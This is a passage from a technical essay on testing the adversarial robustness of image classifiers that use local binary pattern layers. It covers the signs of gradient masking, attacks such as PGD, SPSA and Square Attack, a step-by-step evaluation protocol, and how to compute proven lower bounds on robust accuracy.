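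4. **Random sampling finds adversarial images that the gradient attack missed.** Athalye and colleagues have in mind 100,000 or more random points within the budget. Random search is normally very weak. If the loss is linear and depends equally on 3,072 inputs, the best perturbation raises it √3,072, or about 55, times as much as a typical random one.
5. **A larger budget doesn't help.** Every perturbation within 8 grey levels is also within 16, so the attack should succeed more often as the budget grows.

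The first sign applies only to attacks with full access to the model. Hsain and colleagues found that FGSM did more damage than PGD, but they transferred both attacks from another network, so that result isn't evidence of masking.

A network with a hard LBP layer clearly shows some of these signs. Its gradient is zero, so plain PGD returns the original image at every budget, even an unlimited one. FGSM also returns the original image, so the two attacks tie and the first sign is absent.

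A random starting point can hide the fact that the gradient does nothing. PGD then returns the starting image, which is noisier when the budget is larger, so accuracy still falls as the budget grows. This noise can badly damage comparison codes. Noise spread evenly from −8 to 8 grey levels has a standard deviation of 4.9, almost the same as the noise that left the ordinary LBP with 13.24% accuracy in Alimoussa and El Kaid's test. Random sampling is therefore a more serious attack on an LBP network than on most others.

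### A defence that passes the checks

Athalye and colleagues warn that their list may miss some cases of masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) describe one in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. The defence, parametric noise injection, adds random noise to a network's weights and learns how much to add. Its inventors reported that it shows none of the five signs, and Popovic and colleagues relied on that report without repeating the checks.

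The noise changes on every run, so the same image gives a different gradient each time. Popovic and colleagues averaged 25 gradients at each PGD step to recover the underlying direction. The table shows robust accuracy in per cent for adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes.

| Budget | Without noise, PGD | With noise, PGD | With noise, averaged PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 65.44 | 70.26 | 62.70 |
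| 4/255 | 50.94 | 60.60 | 44.50 |

Under ordinary PGD, the noise seems to raise accuracy by as much as 10 points. Under the averaged attack, the noisy network does worse than the one without noise, and this held for all five versions of the defence on this network. A single noisy gradient still points roughly the right way, which may be why the defence passed the checks. An attack that uses such gradients improves with more steps and larger budgets, but it still misses many adversarial images.

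An LBP layer has no randomness, so averaging over repeated runs wouldn't change anything. But a poor substitute slope can also make the gradient only partly right, as in the tests by Ding, Zhao and colleagues. An LBP network could therefore pass all five checks in the same way.

The comparison with a network without noise was essential. On its own, 44.50% looks like a respectable result for the defence.

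### Why agreement with finite differences proves little

Some experimenters also check the gradient against a finite difference. They move the image a short distance η in a random direction $v$ and compare the measured slope of the loss with the slope that the gradient predicts:

$$\frac{L(x+\eta v)-L(x-\eta v)}{2\eta} \quad\text{against}\quad v\cdot\nabla_x L(x).$$

Comparing the gradient with a finite difference can expose a programming error, but it is almost useless for detecting a gradient masked by a hard threshold. In the earlier example, the pixel is at 131 and the threshold is at 128. The gradient and the finite difference for a one-level step are both zero, so they agree, even though an attacker can change the label by lowering the pixel to 127.

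The same happens with a whole LBP network. In a greyscale image of 32 × 32 pixels, a step of η = 0.01 in a random direction of length 1 moves a typical pixel by 0.08 grey levels, far too little to reverse a comparison between pixels that differ by even one level. Ties are the exception, because any tiny step can break them. The loss may then jump, and dividing the jump by a smaller η gives a larger slope, while the software's gradient stays at zero. A mismatch between the measured slope and the software's gradient is therefore a useful warning, but a match doesn't show that the gradient is useful.

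*DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) used this check on a defence that passes images through randomly chosen learned filters, which have ordinary gradients rather than hard thresholds. The median mismatch was 0.005 to 0.008, depending on the step size, and the paper concluded that the gradients were informative. But the median length of the gradient was 1.67. For an image with the usual 224 × 224 pixels and three colours, the typical slope in a random direction is therefore 1.67/√150,528, or about 0.004. The mismatch is at least as large as this slope, so a gradient with the wrong sign could pass the check.

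Guesmi and Shafique also plotted the loss around an image and took its smooth, nearly flat surface as a good sign. But each pixel in the plot moved by only about a hundredth of a grey level, while their attacks could move it by four levels. An LBP network would give a perfectly flat surface on any image without ties. These objections concern only the diagnostics. They also ran attacks that averaged the gradient over the random filters, and the defence kept about half its accuracy or more.

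### Controls that expose a broken attack

*Keep It Real*, by Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), offers a better control. They tested defences that compress and reconstruct an image before a classifier receives it, in the hope of removing the attacker's changes. One of the compression models, Hyperprior, gave these accuracies with a ResNet50 on ImageNet at ε = 4/255:

| Source of the gradient | Accuracy (%) |
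|---|---|
| No attack | 78.73 |
| Compression model and classifier | 78.84 |
| Classifier alone, ignoring the compression | 48.76 |
| Identity as a stand-in for the compression | 10.94 |
| Network trained to imitate the compression | 0.98 |

Räber and colleagues replaced the real gradient with a random vector and ran PGD for 400 steps. Accuracy was 79.22% with the random vector and 78.92% with the real gradient, so the real gradient was no more useful to the attacker than noise. This control needs only one extra run and would work just as well for an LBP network.

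Their results also show why the number of attack steps matters. Another model, CRDR, has a setting that makes its reconstructions more realistic. With this setting, accuracy at ε = 4/255 was 36.10% after 10 steps of PGD, 23.30% after 50 and 19.22% after 400.

They also argue that because CRDR fails at large budgets, its accuracy at small ones is probably genuine, but this argument is weak. Parametric noise injection also failed at larger budgets, even though masking inflated its accuracy at small ones. An attack with a poor gradient may succeed with a large budget and still fail with a small one.

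The opposite mistake is to treat every failed unbounded attack as proof that the network is weak at the usual budget. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) attacked ordinary networks, without thresholds or defences, that decide whether a voter has marked a bubble on a ballot. The table shows the networks' percentage accuracy under a version of PGD with two different losses. The VGG-16 was trained on a more varied set of marks.

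| Network and loss | 8/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, usual loss | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| ResNet-20, difference of logits | 100 | 50.0 | 0 |
| VGG-16, usual loss | 100 | 0 | 45.3 |
| VGG-16, difference of logits | 100 | 0 | 0 |

With the usual loss, the attack on the ResNet-20 failed even when it could change every pixel completely, and the attack on the VGG-16 became less effective as the perturbation budget grew. Mahmood and colleagues traced this to the saturated softmax described earlier. In one example the two logits were 49.2 and −48.6, far enough apart to make the gradient zero. Using the difference between the logits as the loss fixed the attack.

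If an LBP network fails the unbounded test, the cause may therefore not be its thresholds, and the experimenter should change the loss first. The ballot networks also kept 100% accuracy at 8/255 under the repaired attack. The warning sign correctly indicated a problem with the original attack, but it didn't mean that small changes could easily fool the networks.

### Query attacks for comparison codes

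A query attack avoids the gradient and uses only the network's outputs. SPSA, short for simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, estimates a slope from finite differences. For $n$ random patterns $v_k$, in which every pixel is +1 or −1, it computes

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{L(x+c\,v_k)-L(x-c\,v_k)}{2c}\,v_k$$

and then follows this estimate as PGD would follow the gradient. The step $c$ can be several grey levels, which makes the estimate useful for hard thresholds. With $c = 4$, two neighbouring pixels can move 8 levels relative to each other, so the estimate includes comparisons that a tiny step would never flip. The attack is expensive because all the pixels change at once. If 1,024 pixels matter equally, it takes about a thousand patterns before the effect of one pixel is as large as the noise from the others.

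Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, used SPSA to check for masking in classifiers that compare an image with the training images. For one type, which approximates this comparison with random waves, SPSA reduced accuracy more than gradient attacks with full access to the model did. They correctly concluded that the gradient attacks had overestimated its robustness. They attributed the masking to very high-frequency waves, which would make the gradient change abruptly between nearby images.

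For the other types, SPSA did less damage than the gradient attacks, which Yadav and colleagues took as a sign that there was no masking. This result doesn't rule out masking, because SPSA may have been too weak. Both kinds of attack also used the same loss, and if the softmax saturates, that loss is the same at all nearby points, so finite differences vanish along with the gradient. One of their classifiers kept 73.4% accuracy on images of handwritten Japanese characters at a budget of 40/255, compared with 28.0% for an adversarially trained convolutional network. An attack on the difference of logits would be a natural check on the 73.4% figure.

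Square Attack uses random search and doesn't estimate a gradient. It starts by adding thin vertical stripes that make pixels ε brighter or darker than in the original image. It then repeatedly picks a random square, shifts every pixel in it up or down by ε from its original value, and keeps the change if the correct class's lead shrinks. The squares get smaller as the attack proceeds.

This procedure is weak against the LBP because shifting a whole square by the same amount doesn't change the order of the pixels inside it, except through clipping at black or white. In a 10 × 10 square, 342 pairs of adjacent pixels keep their original order, and only the 116 pairs that cross the border can change. A large square even restores codes that the stripes had altered. An experimenter should add single-pixel changes and small patches with random signs. Otherwise, a high score under Square Attack may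 only mean that the attack rarely changed the codes.

### A protocol for an LBP network

A thorough test of a network with an LBP layer could have these steps:

1. **Train a matched network.** Give it the same layers, data and training, but feed it the eight differences at each pixel instead of the eight bits. If the LBP network has adversarial training, the matched one needs it too. Attack the matched network just as thoroughly, because adversarial training can cause masking of its own. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, reports this for some settings of TRADES, a popular variant.
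2. **Check the gradient.** Count the images for which it is exactly zero, and run the attack once with random vectors in its place.
3. **Run PGD with backward-pass substitution.** Try several slopes, such as τ = 10, 50 and 200, with several random starts and the difference of logits as the loss. Add steps until accuracy stops falling.
4. **Transfer images from a soft twin.** This is a copy that uses sigmoids in both passes. Train it to reproduce the logits of the real network, because merely swapping in a smooth function worked poorly against thermometer encoding.
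5. **Run query attacks and random sampling.** Use SPSA with steps of several grey levels, and Square Attack with the small patches described above.
6. **Vary the budget.** Include an unlimited one.
7. **Round the attacked images to whole grey levels and test them again.** In a flat area, a change of a millionth of a grey level can flip an LBP bit, but an ordinary image file can't store it.

Only images that survive every attack within the budget count as robust, and the resulting accuracy is still an upper bound.

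### A lower bound from the bits that can't flip

A lower bound requires a proof. The bit-flip condition derived earlier identifies the LBP bits that no attack within the budget can change. The proof keeps these bits fixed, assigns every other bit the interval [0, 1], and propagates these values through the network.

If a unit computes $\sum_i w_i b_i + a$ and each input $b_i$ lies between $l_i$ and $u_i$, its lowest possible output is

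$$\sum_{w_i>0} w_i l_i + \sum_{w_i<0} w_i u_i + a.$$

Swapping $l_i$ and $u_i$ gives the highest value. A ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers, so it can be applied to both ends of the interval. The answer is proven if the correct class's lowest output score is above every other class's highest.

In the earlier patch, with a centre of 120 and ε = 8, the bits for the neighbours at 140, 90 and 200 are fixed at 1, 0 and 1. Suppose a unit gives these bits weights of 3, −2 and 2, and gives weights of 1 to each of the bits for 121, 122 and 125, 0.5 to the bit for 118 and −0.5 to the bit for 119. The fixed bits contribute 5 and the other five contribute between −0.5 and 3.5, so the output lies between 4.5 and 8.5. If the network chooses the correct class whenever this output exceeds 4, no attack within the budget can change its answer. If the output has to exceed 5, these bounds no longer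 prove that.

In this patch the attacker can produce every combination of the five bits, so the bound is exact. In a whole image the bound is usually loose, because it ignores dependencies between bits. For example, the two bits that adjacent pixels share can't both be 0. If a unit gives both bits a weight of 1, the intervals allow a contribution of 0, but the true minimum is 1. Bounding such pairs together would tighten the bound in the first layer.

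The intervals also tend to widen with every layer, so the proof may fail for most images, especially those with large flat areas. If the network also receives raw pixels, as LBPNet may, each pixel needs an interval too, from ε below its original value to ε above it.

### Reading the results

This table shows the robust accuracy, in per cent at ε = 8/255, of four hypothetical LBP networks, each of which classifies 78% of unaltered images correctly. The column for the matched network gives its accuracy under all attacks combined.

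| Network | Matched network | PGD with substitute slopes | Transfer from soft twin | Query attacks | PGD, unlimited budget | Proven lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 11 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 55 | 31 | 24 | 20 | 0 |
| C | 45 | 47 | 60 | 58 | 0 | 3 |
| D | 0 | 34 | 49 | 46 | 0 | 22 |

Network A has almost no robustness, so if plain PGD had left its accuracy at 78%, nearly all of that accuracy would have been due to masked gradients.

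Network B's robust accuracy is at most 24%, but the exact value is unknown. PGD fails even with an unlimited budget and does worse than transfer and query attacks, so the experimenter should try other slopes and another loss before drawing any conclusion. Network B's lead over the matched network may disappear.

Network C shows no clear benefit from the encoding. Attacks on it behave as they should, but with 1,000 test images, its 2-point lead could easily be due to chance. Most of its robustness probably comes from adversarial training, since the matched network is nearly as robust.

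Network D has a true robust accuracy between 22% and 34%. The matched network's is 0%, so the LBP network is at least 22 points more robust on these test images, even if later attacks are stronger. The other three networks can't be proved more robust than their matched networks in this way, because their lower bounds don't exceed the accuracy measured for those networks.
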